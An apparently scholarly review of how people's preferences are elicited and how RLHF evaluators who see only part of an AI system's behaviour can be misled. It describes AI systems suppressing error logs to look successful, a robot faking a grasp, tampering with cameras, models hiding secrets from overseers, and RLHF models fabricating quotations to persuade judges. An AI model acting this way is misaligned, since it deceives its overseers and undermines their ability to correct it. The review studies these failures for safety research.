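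Ha and Haddawy used a simpler rule. They found the two attributes that ranked the remaining plans most differently and asked how much one mattered relative to the other. In 500 simulated problems, their first question eliminated on average 89 percent as many plans as the best possible question would have, compared with 65 percent for a question about two attributes chosen at random. In the thrombosis problem, they began with 1,022 plans and could discard all but 91 without knowing any weights. Comparing bleeding with clots in the lungs left 25, and comparing these two with death left 4. Nobody had to say how much money a life is worth, which is probably the question people would have found hardest. I think this is the best argument for query design, since it shows that we can sometimes avoid asking a difficult question.

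Neither paper tests whether people can answer the questions that remain. Braziunas and Boutilier generated the answers by computer and assumed they already knew the utilities that whole-outcome questions are supposed to supply. They also never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This saves time, but someone who misunderstood every question would still look consistent.

### Trying an outcome first

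Someone who can't imagine an outcome may be able to try it. In an experiment first published in 2008, Hui and Boutilier asked people about a toolbar that suggests font styles for highlighting a phrase in PowerPoint. There were 18 possible outcomes, which differed in how many steps a suggestion saved (zero, two or four), how many icons the toolbar showed (one, five or ten), and whether the task was easy or hard.

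Thirteen people saw screenshots and imagined using the toolbar, while eight others used it. For each question, the eight did ten highlighting tasks with one version of the toolbar and another ten with a mixture of the best and worst versions, then said which set they preferred. For a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best toolbar, seven of the ten tasks came with the best version and three with the worst, in random order, so participants no longer had to work out what 70 percent meant.

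Because this took so long, Hui and Boutilier also tried two hybrids. One group had a short training session with the toolbar and then imagined the outcomes. The other had the same training, used the toolbar to answer five questions, and then imagined the outcomes for the rest.

| How people judged the outcomes | People | Average time | Utilities compared with imagining alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining alone | 13 | 30 minutes | – |
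| Using the toolbar for every question | 8 | 2 hours | Mostly higher |
| Short training, then imagining | 9 | 30 minutes | Mostly lower |
| Short training, five hands-on questions, then imagining | 8 | 60 minutes | Closer to those of people who used it throughout |

The average utilities of people who used the toolbar differed from those of people who imagined it (p < 0.01 in a joint test of all outcomes). When each outcome was tested separately, only one differed significantly, about what chance would produce in 18 tests. The joint test is also weak evidence, because it compares many averages among only 21 people. Both hybrid groups also differed from the imagining group in the joint test, but not significantly on any single outcome.

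Hui and Boutilier suggest that people who only imagine the toolbar don't appreciate how much effort it saves over many tasks. But when the task was hard and the right icon sat among nine others, people who tried the toolbar liked it less than those who imagined it, perhaps because those who imagined it didn't foresee how hard it would be to find the icon.

After a short training session, people's answers moved away from those of the hands-on group. According to Hui and Boutilier, the session was long enough for people to notice the effort of searching through icons but too short for them to see the benefits. If so, a little experience made people's answers worse than no experience did. Designers therefore can't assume that a quick demonstration moves evaluators towards the opinion they would form after a month.

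Hui and Boutilier believe the hands-on answers were closer to people's true preferences, but say their experiment can't prove it. They had no independent evidence of what people liked, such as which toolbar they would have kept using. The hands-on group also got tired and needed breaks, while some people in the imagining group contradicted themselves.

Replacing a gamble with a series of tasks also changes the question. Someone who highlights phrases all day will get a mixture of good and bad suggestions, but a patient has an operation only once, and a sequence of ten trials cannot show her what it is like to risk dying.

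### What people think the questions mean

Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *How well do participants understand the questions asked…*, watched 27 people think aloud while completing a questionnaire that applies the weighted sum. It covers nine aspects of health and wellbeing with five levels each, which gives nearly two million combinations. Participants ranked the nine problems at their worst, rated how much getting rid of each one would matter, and placed the intermediate levels on scales from 0 to 100. They then compared the worst combination with death and placed death on the same kind of scale.

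The researchers judged that 18 of the 27 people had made at least one mistake so serious that the answer couldn't reflect their preferences. Fifteen made such a mistake when placing the intermediate levels, 13 when placing death, 7 when rating the improvements and 5 when ranking the problems.

The local scales caused the most trouble, though they should have been the easiest part. Many participants expected "no problems" to be 0, but the questionnaire put it at 100. Others thought they were rating how often "sometimes" is, or how closely a level matched their own health. One participant got the scale backwards and still called the tasks simple and intuitive, so asking people whether they have understood is a weak safeguard.

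Reversing the scale could fix some of this. Peasgood and colleagues doubt that clearer instructions would be enough, because many people didn't read the existing ones in full, even with a researcher watching. They recommend that an interviewer guide people through the questions.

Some difficulties had little to do with presentation. Although the ranking task told people to imagine one problem and no others, 12 assumed that problems would affect one another. Peasgood and colleagues class this as minor because it happens with other methods too, but it can distort a weighted sum. Suppose someone gives immobility a high weight because it would leave her lonely. Even if she is right, loneliness has its own weight, so the formula counts it twice for a person who is both immobile and lonely.

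This study was small, relied on the researchers' judgment, and had no comparison group answering questions about whole outcomes, so it doesn't show that local questions are worse. But it does show that people can misread local questions in ways that can't be detected in the data. Analysts using this questionnaire normally exclude people who reverse at least three of the scales or who place death at 100. Someone who rates her present health instead of the imagined condition would pass both checks.

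Health economists have more experience checking comprehension in discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes. Pearce, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, reviewed 75 health studies that considered understanding in some way, and found little agreement about what it means or how to measure it. Of the 52 studies that applied the method to a practical question, 18 dealt with understanding only by trying out the questionnaire beforehand. Seven of the 18 didn't report what the trial found. All but one implied that people understood well enough to go ahead. In the other, half the participants found the questionnaire confusing.

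Other studies add checks to the questionnaire. Some repeat an earlier choice to detect inconsistent answers. Others include a choice in which one option is better in every respect, so anyone who picks the worse option has misread the question or wasn't paying attention. Neither check tests whether a person knows what severe fatigue would be like.

### Training people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tried to influence people to choose more as an RLHF developer's preference model assumes they do. When such a model fits badly, developers usually adjust it instead.

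Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses a point, each coin gains a point, reaching the destination gains 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. Under one model of their choices, people prefer the path with the higher score so far, known as the partial return. Under another, they prefer the path with lower regret, the gap between the best final score possible from the path's starting point and the best still possible after taking the path.

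Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, so the best possible final score is 45. Path A takes three moves to reach a coin and ends six moves from the destination. Path B goes three moves straight towards the destination and ends two moves away.

| Path | Score so far | Best final score still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 − 6 + 50 = 42 | 3 |
| B | −3 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 | 0 |

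A has the higher partial return, but B has the lower regret. A developer who assumes the wrong model of how people choose will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice.

The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to one model or the other. Showing the relevant number beside each path worked for both models (p < 0.01, about 40 people in each group), but designers can do this only when they already know the rewards. Training also worked for both (p < 0.01, 10 people in each group). Participants learned to calculate the relevant number, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named it, such as which path had the highest score so far.

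The mildest intervention changed only the wording of the question and was tested on groups of nine people. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, moved their choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly change how well regret fitted their choices. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, neither of two reworded questions moved people significantly towards the model it was meant to favour, and one moved them towards the other model.

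These p-values probably overstate the certainty. The tests treat each answer as a separate observation, but in the training experiment nearly 500 answers per group came from only 10 people. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first experiment on wording because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended in a sheep. The results therefore describe people who already understood the game fairly well.

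The experiment aimed to make people's choices fit the model, not to improve their understanding. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values. Afterwards they asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2, so people in the second group were often following a rule they didn't agree with.

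That isn't necessarily bad, because a developer who knows what question people are answering can interpret their answers correctly, even if the developer would have chosen a different question. In the game, reward functions learned from the regret group's answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from untrained people's answers. But a closer fit between people's answers and the model doesn't guarantee a better result. Training people to use partial return made their answers fit that model much better, yet the resulting driving was still comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to different reward functions fitting the answers equally well.

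Training may have improved some people's understanding by teaching them to look at where a path leads, which they had overlooked. The researchers also tested whether the skill carried over to a new game set in space, with different rewards. People trained on partial return kept using it, but the answers of those trained on regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained people's did. The regret-trained group also found it harder to concentrate and to calculate the number they had learned to use. The untrained group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well, so there was less room for improvement.

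### A long plan written by an AI system

Suppose an AI system writes a 200-page plan, including all the code, for moving a hospital's patient records to new software, and the managers must choose between it and a similar plan.

Local questions need attributes that mean something to the person answering. The managers know what cost, downtime and lost records mean to them, so an analyst could get sensible weights. But nobody can look up how much downtime a plan will cause, the way a hire-car company can look up how many doors a car has. Someone has to predict it from the 200 pages, which scalable oversight aims to help people do. If the summary lists four hours of downtime but the code would cause three days, the managers' utility function will give the correct value for an outcome the plan won't produce. Any consequence missing from the list of attributes gets no weight.

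To choose questions by their value, the analyst needs the same predictions and an estimate of how reliable the managers' answers are. With both, she might discover that only the trade-off between cost and downtime matters, which would save a lot of work. But she couldn't learn from questions about preferences whether the code deletes some patients' allergy records. There are also formal limits on what any set of questions can reveal about someone who misjudges the outcomes.

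Letting people try an outcome works only if they can sample it safely and often enough. The hospital could run the new software on a copy of its records for a week, and staff would learn things about it that they couldn't learn from any description. But a trial can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't appear in ten trial runs. A trial on copied records also can't show what happens two years later to a patient whose allergy has disappeared from the file.

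Comprehension checks and training with feedback need a designer who already knows the correct reading. She could plant faults in some plans and see whether the managers find them. This would be a useful test, but only for faults she can think of. In the grid game, the researchers could teach people to judge where a path leads because a computer could work out the best possible score from every square. There is no such calculation for the hospital. Asking the managers which plan leaves the hospital in a better position would tell them what to judge, but they would still have to work out the answer from the plans.

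## Theory: what is learned from evaluators who misjudge outcomes

Suppose an AI assistant installs software on a server. Its supervisor reads the log afterwards and says whether she prefers this attempt to another. She can't see the server itself, and the assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation may leave the same empty log as a successful one.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of situations like this under partial observability, meaning that the evaluator sees only part of what the AI system did or caused. The paper examines what a developer would learn from an unlimited number of the evaluator's comparisons, so that random error has no effect.

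### An evaluator who sees everything

In the model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states, such as "driver installed" or "installation failed". Each state has a reward, and the value G(s) of a sequence s is the sum of its rewards. An evaluator who sees two complete sequences chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with an added number, β, that measures how strongly she responds to differences in value.

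With enough comparisons, the developer can estimate the probability that the evaluator prefers the first sequence in each pair. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value between the two sequences. Once the developer sets the value of one sequence, these differences determine the values of all the others.

Her choices therefore determine G up to an added constant, a result Lang and colleagues take from earlier work by Joar Skalse and others. The constant doesn't matter, because adding 5 to the value of every sequence leaves the best strategy unchanged. So if she sees everything and chooses according to the formula, the developer can learn all he needs, however noisy her individual choices are.

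### An evaluator who sees only a log

Now suppose she sees an observation o, such as a log, instead of the full sequence. She forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the log. She then values the log at the expected value of those sequences:

value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

Her choices follow the same formula as before, with these expected values in place of the true ones.

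Say that a clean installation is worth 10 to her and a failure with an error message is worth 0. A failure that the assistant hides is worth −2, because nobody will know to fix it. Clean installations and hidden failures both leave an empty log. When she sees one, she believes there is an 80 percent chance that the installation was clean and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values the empty log at

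0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6.

A hidden failure is worth −2, but the evaluator rates it at 7.6 because she can't tell it from a clean installation. She rates a visible failure at 0. With β at 1, she would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one more than 99.9 percent of the time.

She hasn't reasoned badly, and her belief is accurate if four in five empty logs do come from clean installations. The problem is that the developer treats her judgment of a log as a judgment of the installation.

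In ordinary RLHF, the developer assumes that the evaluator saw everything, then looks for values of complete sequences that explain her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that he will recover each sequence's apparent value, again up to a constant, if a given state always produces the same observation. In the example, he would conclude that hidden failures and clean installations are equally good.

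### Why training rewards looking good

Suppose installations succeed half the time and the assistant can handle logging in three ways. It can keep an ordinary log, which records only errors, it can suppress the errors, or it can log every step. Logging every step makes both success and failure obvious but gives the evaluator a thousand lines to read. She dislikes reading them, so she values a success with this log at 9 instead of 10.

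The table shows each strategy's average value and its apparent value to two evaluators. The trusting evaluator believes there is an 80 percent chance that an empty log means a clean installation. The suspicious one believes the chance is 30 percent, so she values an empty log at only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6.

| Strategy | Real value | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
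|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 5 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Suppress errors | 4 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Log every step | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The ordinary log is the best strategy, but RLHF does not select it with either evaluator. The assistant learns to suppress errors when the evaluator is trusting and to log every step when the evaluator is suspicious.

Lang and colleagues define a type of failure for each case, using two errors. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its real value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its real value exceeds its apparent value, or zero if it doesn't. They average each error over all the sequences a strategy might produce.

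A strategy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than the best strategy's. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. Suppressing errors fits this definition. A hidden failure looks 9.6 better than it is and happens half the time, so the average overestimation is 4.8, compared with zero for the ordinary log. The apparent value doubles from 3.8 to 7.6.

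A strategy shows overjustification if it lowers both the average underestimation error and the real value. Logging every step reduces the suspicious evaluator's average underestimation from 4.2 to zero, but also reduces the real value from 5 to 4.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

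Their theorem shows that at least one of these failures must occur if a given state always produces the same observation, the strategy that RLHF selects is not among the truly best ones, and RLHF could not have selected the truly best strategy used for comparison.

The proof rests on a simple equation:

apparent value = real value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The strategy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best strategy. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower real value is called overjustification.

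Neither failure has to occur if the strategy that looks best is also the best, so the theorem doesn't show that hidden information always leads to bad behaviour. The theorem also describes the end point of perfect training on unlimited data, which real training may never reach.

If the trusting evaluator knows that the assistant always suppresses errors, she should realise that only half of the empty logs come from clean installations and value them at 4, the strategy's real value. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and real value are equal whenever the evaluator knows exactly what strategy the AI system follows and reasons perfectly. But they regard these conditions as unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet by changing the strategy while the evaluator is still forming her view of it.

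In another set of simulations, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. A successful installation always leaves a message, so silence means that the assistant either hid a failure or never tried. A failure lowers the assistant's score by 5, and hiding it lowers the score by a further r. If the evaluator sees no message and thinks there is a probability p that the assistant hid a failure, she lowers the score by p × (5 + r). The assistant therefore gets a better score from her by hiding a failure whenever p × (5 + r) is less than 5. If r is 5, for example, this happens when she puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50 percent.

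In the simulations, the assistant switched between honest and deceptive behaviour exactly where this calculation predicts. In a second example, an empty log could also mean success, and a trusting evaluator led the assistant to skip the installation. The evaluators were formulas, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how real people would respond to such logs.

### What no comparison can reveal

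The developer's mistake was to assume that the evaluator saw everything. Suppose he now knows that she sees only the log, and even knows that she holds the trusting evaluator's 80/20 belief. From her choices he can work out that an empty log is worth 7.6 more to her than an error message. With a visible failure set to 0, the value of a clean installation (c) and the value of a hidden failure (h) must satisfy

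0.8c + 0.2h = 7.6.

The true values, 10 and −2, satisfy this equation, but so do many others.

| Clean installation | Hidden failure | Value of an empty log | What the assistant should do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 7.6 | Show it |
| 9 | 2 | 7.6 | Hide it |
| 7 | 10 | 7.6 | Hide it, and fail on purpose next time |

Three evaluators with these three sets of values would choose between logs with the same probabilities. So the developer can't learn from their choices whether hiding a failure is worse than showing it, however many choices he collects.

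Lang and colleagues call a set of values feedback-compatible if it would produce the evaluator's actual choice probabilities. They prove that every feedback-compatible set equals the true values plus a constant plus some element of

ker B ∩ im Γ,

which they call the ambiguity. Both parts have a fairly simple meaning. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the values of sequences that leaves the expected value of every observation the same. Subtracting 1 from clean installations and adding 4 to hidden failures is such a change, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every pattern of values that can come from giving each state a reward and adding the rewards up. The ambiguity consists of the changes that meet both conditions.

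The central argument against relying on better questions is that the ambiguity remains even after the evaluator has made every comparison. Query design determines only which comparisons she makes. An analyst who picks the ten most informative ones may save her a lot of time, but he can't learn more from those ten than from the full set.

We could settle her values by asking her in words whether she would rather have a failure that she knows about or one that she doesn't. She would surely choose the first, and a standard gamble could measure how much she prefers it. The argument above doesn't rule this out, because it concerns comparisons between logs.

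But knowing that a hidden failure is worth −2 helps in training only if the developer can tell which empty logs come from a hidden failure. In this small example he could check the server, but there is no such simple check for the 200-page hospital plan. I think asking in words is a good way to learn what people value, but it doesn't solve most of the difficulty with advanced AI.

The ambiguity sometimes vanishes. Suppose the evaluator also reads logs from an old server, where she expects installations to go wrong. When she sees an empty log from that server, she believes there is only a 30 percent chance that the installation was clean, and so values the log at 1.6. If the outcomes are worth the same to her on both servers, the developer now has two equations:

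0.8c + 0.2h = 7.6
0.3c + 0.7h = 1.6

The only solution is c = 10 and h = −2. Adding the second server changes which questions the evaluator is asked, so query design can remove an ambiguity that a less informative set of questions would leave. This works only if some available observation leads the evaluator to a different belief.

Lang and colleagues give an example of each kind. In their second installation problem, silence means that the assistant either installed a package called NumPy without reporting it or never tried. The value the evaluator places on stopping early can be inferred from her choices between other logs. This leaves the value of the silent installation as the only unknown, which resolves the ambiguity. In the CUDA problem, the ambiguity remains because a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant had switched off error reporting. All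 her choices are therefore compatible with a set of values that gives a huge reward for succeeding with error reporting off, and an assistant trained on those values would learn to switch it off.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

The main reply to the argument is that developers can model what the evaluator believes and interpret her answers accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to select the best available strategy. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best strategy in three of them. Ambiguity explains the remaining failure. It was also present in one of the successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

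The developer in these simulations knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. In practice he would have to estimate them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The effect of a given error depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ between observations. Suppose she puts the chance of a clean installation on the old server at 30 percent, but the developer thinks she puts it at 25. He will conclude that a hidden failure is worth about −1.1, which is somewhat off but correctly negative. Now suppose her true belief about the old server is 75 percent, close to her 80 percent for the new one, and he takes it to be 70. The same five-point error now leads him to conclude that a hidden failure is worth 2.8, and therefore that hiding a failure is better than showing it.

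Correcting for beliefs can also backfire when more than one set of values still fits the feedback. The developer might settle on the values 7 and 10 from the table above and train an assistant that sabotages installations. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some values compatible with the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

The theory so far assumes that the evaluator can assign a probability to every possible sequence of states, which nobody could do for a real computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. The value of a behaviour is then the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. She rates the behaviour by the features she believes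 it has, which may differ from the features it actually has.

In one of their examples, an evaluator reads several programs in full. One is valid but contains a security flaw that she doesn't notice. If validity is worth 4 to her and a security flaw −8, she rates the program at 4 when it is worth −4. If she notices no flaw in any of the programs, her ratings contain no information about how she values flaws, and a set of values that rewards flaws fits her ratings perfectly.

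Lang and Forré then add a program with a flaw that she does notice. She rates it at −4, whereas she rates a program that seems flawless to her at 4, so a flaw lowers a program's value to her by 8. The developer can now give the first program its correct value of −4, even though she still thinks it is fine, because her answers about other programs reveal what she values.

To make this correction, the developer needs to know which features matter to the evaluator, which features she believed were present in each program, and which were actually present. The last requirement is the hardest. Someone who knows which programs contain security flaws could tell the evaluator, and she could then judge them correctly herself. Unless the developer has other information about her values, she must also notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, or he can't learn from her ratings how bad it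 is.

Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can sometimes fill such gaps. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so she can't distinguish some scenes from their mirror images. Some ambiguity remains if the developer assumes only that nothing except pressing the button can earn a reward, but it disappears if he also assumes that she doesn't care whether a scene is mirrored.

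One proposal would avoid the need to list features and beliefs by hand. A large AI model turns whatever it reads into a long list of internal numbers, and there is evidence that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. The developer would take a very capable model and make a second version with the evaluator's blind spots. He would feed the second version what the evaluator saw and find the weights on its internal numbers that best predict her ratings. He would then apply the same weights to the original model's internal numbers for the complete behaviour. If those numbers reflect a security flaw that the evaluator missed, the score should fall.

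This would be an advance, since nobody would have to identify the flaw explicitly. But it depends on building a version of the model that misses what the evaluator misses, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. A model told to think like a person might change its answers but still represent the flaw internally. The flaw could then be weighted as if the evaluator had approved of it. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal, so it is not yet a reason to trust feedback from people who can't judge what they see.

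### Asking the model what it knows

If the assistant's internal workings already register that the installation failed, the evaluator could try asking it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report information that it has and its evaluator lacks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, then searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model has information about the tampering that a person who looks only at the predicted footage lacks.

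*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises why training a model to answer questions by rewarding answers that the evaluator marks as correct might not work. The training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available.

In the installation example, suppose the evaluator asks whether the software works. When she can see for herself whether it does, both kinds of model give the same answer. When a failure is hidden and she thinks the installation was clean, she marks the direct translator's "no" wrong and the human simulator's "yes" right, so training on her marks would favour the human simulator. If the developer removes every question that she might mark wrongly, neither kind has an advantage, and he can't tell from the answers which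 one he has trained.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training method with no preference among robustly capable agents can't guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. But it also shows that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, so evaluating their answers correctly does give them an incentive to be honest.

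The title overstates the theorem. A method that can't guarantee honesty might still produce it nearly every time, and real training may favour some kinds of agent, perhaps including honest ones. But the theorem does show that correct marks alone don't guarantee honesty, so developers need some further reason to expect it on questions nobody can check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An advanced system might organise the world in concepts that people don't have. If a question is then about something that has no counterpart in the system's model, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

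Researchers have made some progress on easier versions of this problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue.

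Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argues that existing test models fall short in several respects. Finke trained models to look for security flaws and to withhold their findings when they predict the overseer doesn't know the answer. The strongest of these models resisted elicitation much better than earlier ones, so success on the earlier models may be weak evidence of success on harder cases. In both studies the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and could check whether they had uncovered the withheld information, but an evaluator who asks a real system about a plan has no known answer to check against.

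A good solution to eliciting latent knowledge would avoid the argument about ambiguity, because the evaluator could question the AI system and judge its behaviour with more information. Like debate between AI systems or breaking a task into smaller parts, eliciting latent knowledge aims to make the evaluator better at judging.

### Not seeing and not understanding

The supervisor with the empty log can't see what happened, while the programmer who misses the security flaw has the whole program in front of her. Showing people more solves the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

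The mathematics of Lang and colleagues can represent both an evaluator who lacks access to a behaviour and one who lacks the ability to judge it, since it allows her belief to be any probability distribution over sequences, whatever she has seen. But it suits the first case much better. Suppose a mathematician reads a complete proof and can't decide whether it is correct. She isn't wondering which of several events took place, because she has seen all of it. Lang and Forré handle this case more naturally by treating correctness as a feature and letting her belief about it differ from the truth. They also explicitly separate lack of access from lack of ability to judge.

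Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, also covers both cases, with much weaker assumptions. He models an evaluator by the distinctions she can perceive. Her perception sorts everything she might look at into groups whose members she can't tell apart, so she must judge all members of a group the same way. If a safe program and an unsafe one fall into the same group, she will give them the same verdict, and at least one verdict will be wrong. This is true whether the difference was hidden from her or visible but beyond her understanding.

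The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single author, who works at the software company Incorta, and it has probably had little outside review. The step described here doesn't depend much on review, because it follows in one line from the definitions. But the definitions may not fit real people well. They assume that an evaluator sorts programs into fixed groups, and a reviewer who catches a flaw on Monday may miss it on Friday. Mahran's model also leaves out anything an evaluator remembers from one question to the next.

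The result applies less directly to comparisons than it may seem to. Mahran notes that seeing two things side by side differs from seeing them separately. Someone who would approve either of two programs on its own might notice, on seeing both, that one checks passwords and the other doesn't. This is a reason to ask people to compare outputs instead of rating them one at a time. But besides noticing a difference, they also have to know which output is better.

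In Mahran's framework, a second evaluator helps only if she can distinguish at least one pair of outcomes that the first can't. Ten reviewers with the same training and the same blind spots can distinguish no more pairs than one of them can, even though their agreement would look reassuring in the data.

His limit concerns an evaluator's verdicts, while Lang and Forré are concerned with her values. The programmer who misses one flaw gives a wrong verdict on that program, but her other answers may still reveal exactly how much she dislikes flaws. A developer can therefore sometimes learn what an evaluator wants despite her blind spots, but something other than her own judgment has to establish which outputs give it to her.

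Both Lang papers assume that the evaluator's answers reflect fixed values. If she forms a preference while answering, there may be no true G to recover, and modelling her beliefs won't supply one. Lang and colleagues also leave out AI systems that describe their own results to the evaluator, such as one that manages her savings and reports gains that don't exist. Language models routinely describe their results when they summarise their work, so the evaluator's belief may depend on the model's account as well as on what happened.

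## Experiments with people who judge AI outputs

An AI system misled its evaluators in one of the first projects to train such systems on human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked non-experts to choose between pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and trained the system on their choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

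The evaluators presumably knew what a grasp was, but the picture didn't show whether one had happened, so this was a case of partial observability. The researchers solved it by changing the query design, adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. This worked because they had spotted the trick and knew what the picture lacked. OpenAI warned that the method was only as good as the evaluators' intuition about what correct behaviour looks like. According to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, said that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

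### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

People who judge a language model's answer can usually see all of it but may not have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early test of whether, under these conditions, RLHF makes a model right more often or only more convincing.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a programming problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

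The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the questions, the researchers ran RLHF with two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about similar questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. For the programs, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

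Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Each task had 250 questions. No judge saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and judges were paid more for correct judgments.

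| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise can't be due to the model failing on different questions.

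Guessing at random between two answers is wrong half the time. On the question task, evaluators did only a little better than that before RLHF, and in one case did worse than that afterwards. The time limit probably explains their poor performance before RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes. In the three minutes allowed, an evaluator could read perhaps a fifth of a passage.

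The error rate rose for most evaluators, including 71 percent with the first reward model, 76 percent with the second and 90 percent on programs. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is only just below the usual threshold and is based on ten people. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more inputs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

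In their most informative check, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a further training run. The model then got more answers right, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the persuasiveness came from the flawed reward, as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict, and not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

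One question was what would happen if funders redirected money to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money to invest. After RLHF, it supported the same answer with invented quotations full of statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

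In other cases the model quoted real fragments of the passage that supported the wrong answer. These errors are harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it. The arguments also became more consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so an evaluator could tell that something was wrong without consulting the passage.

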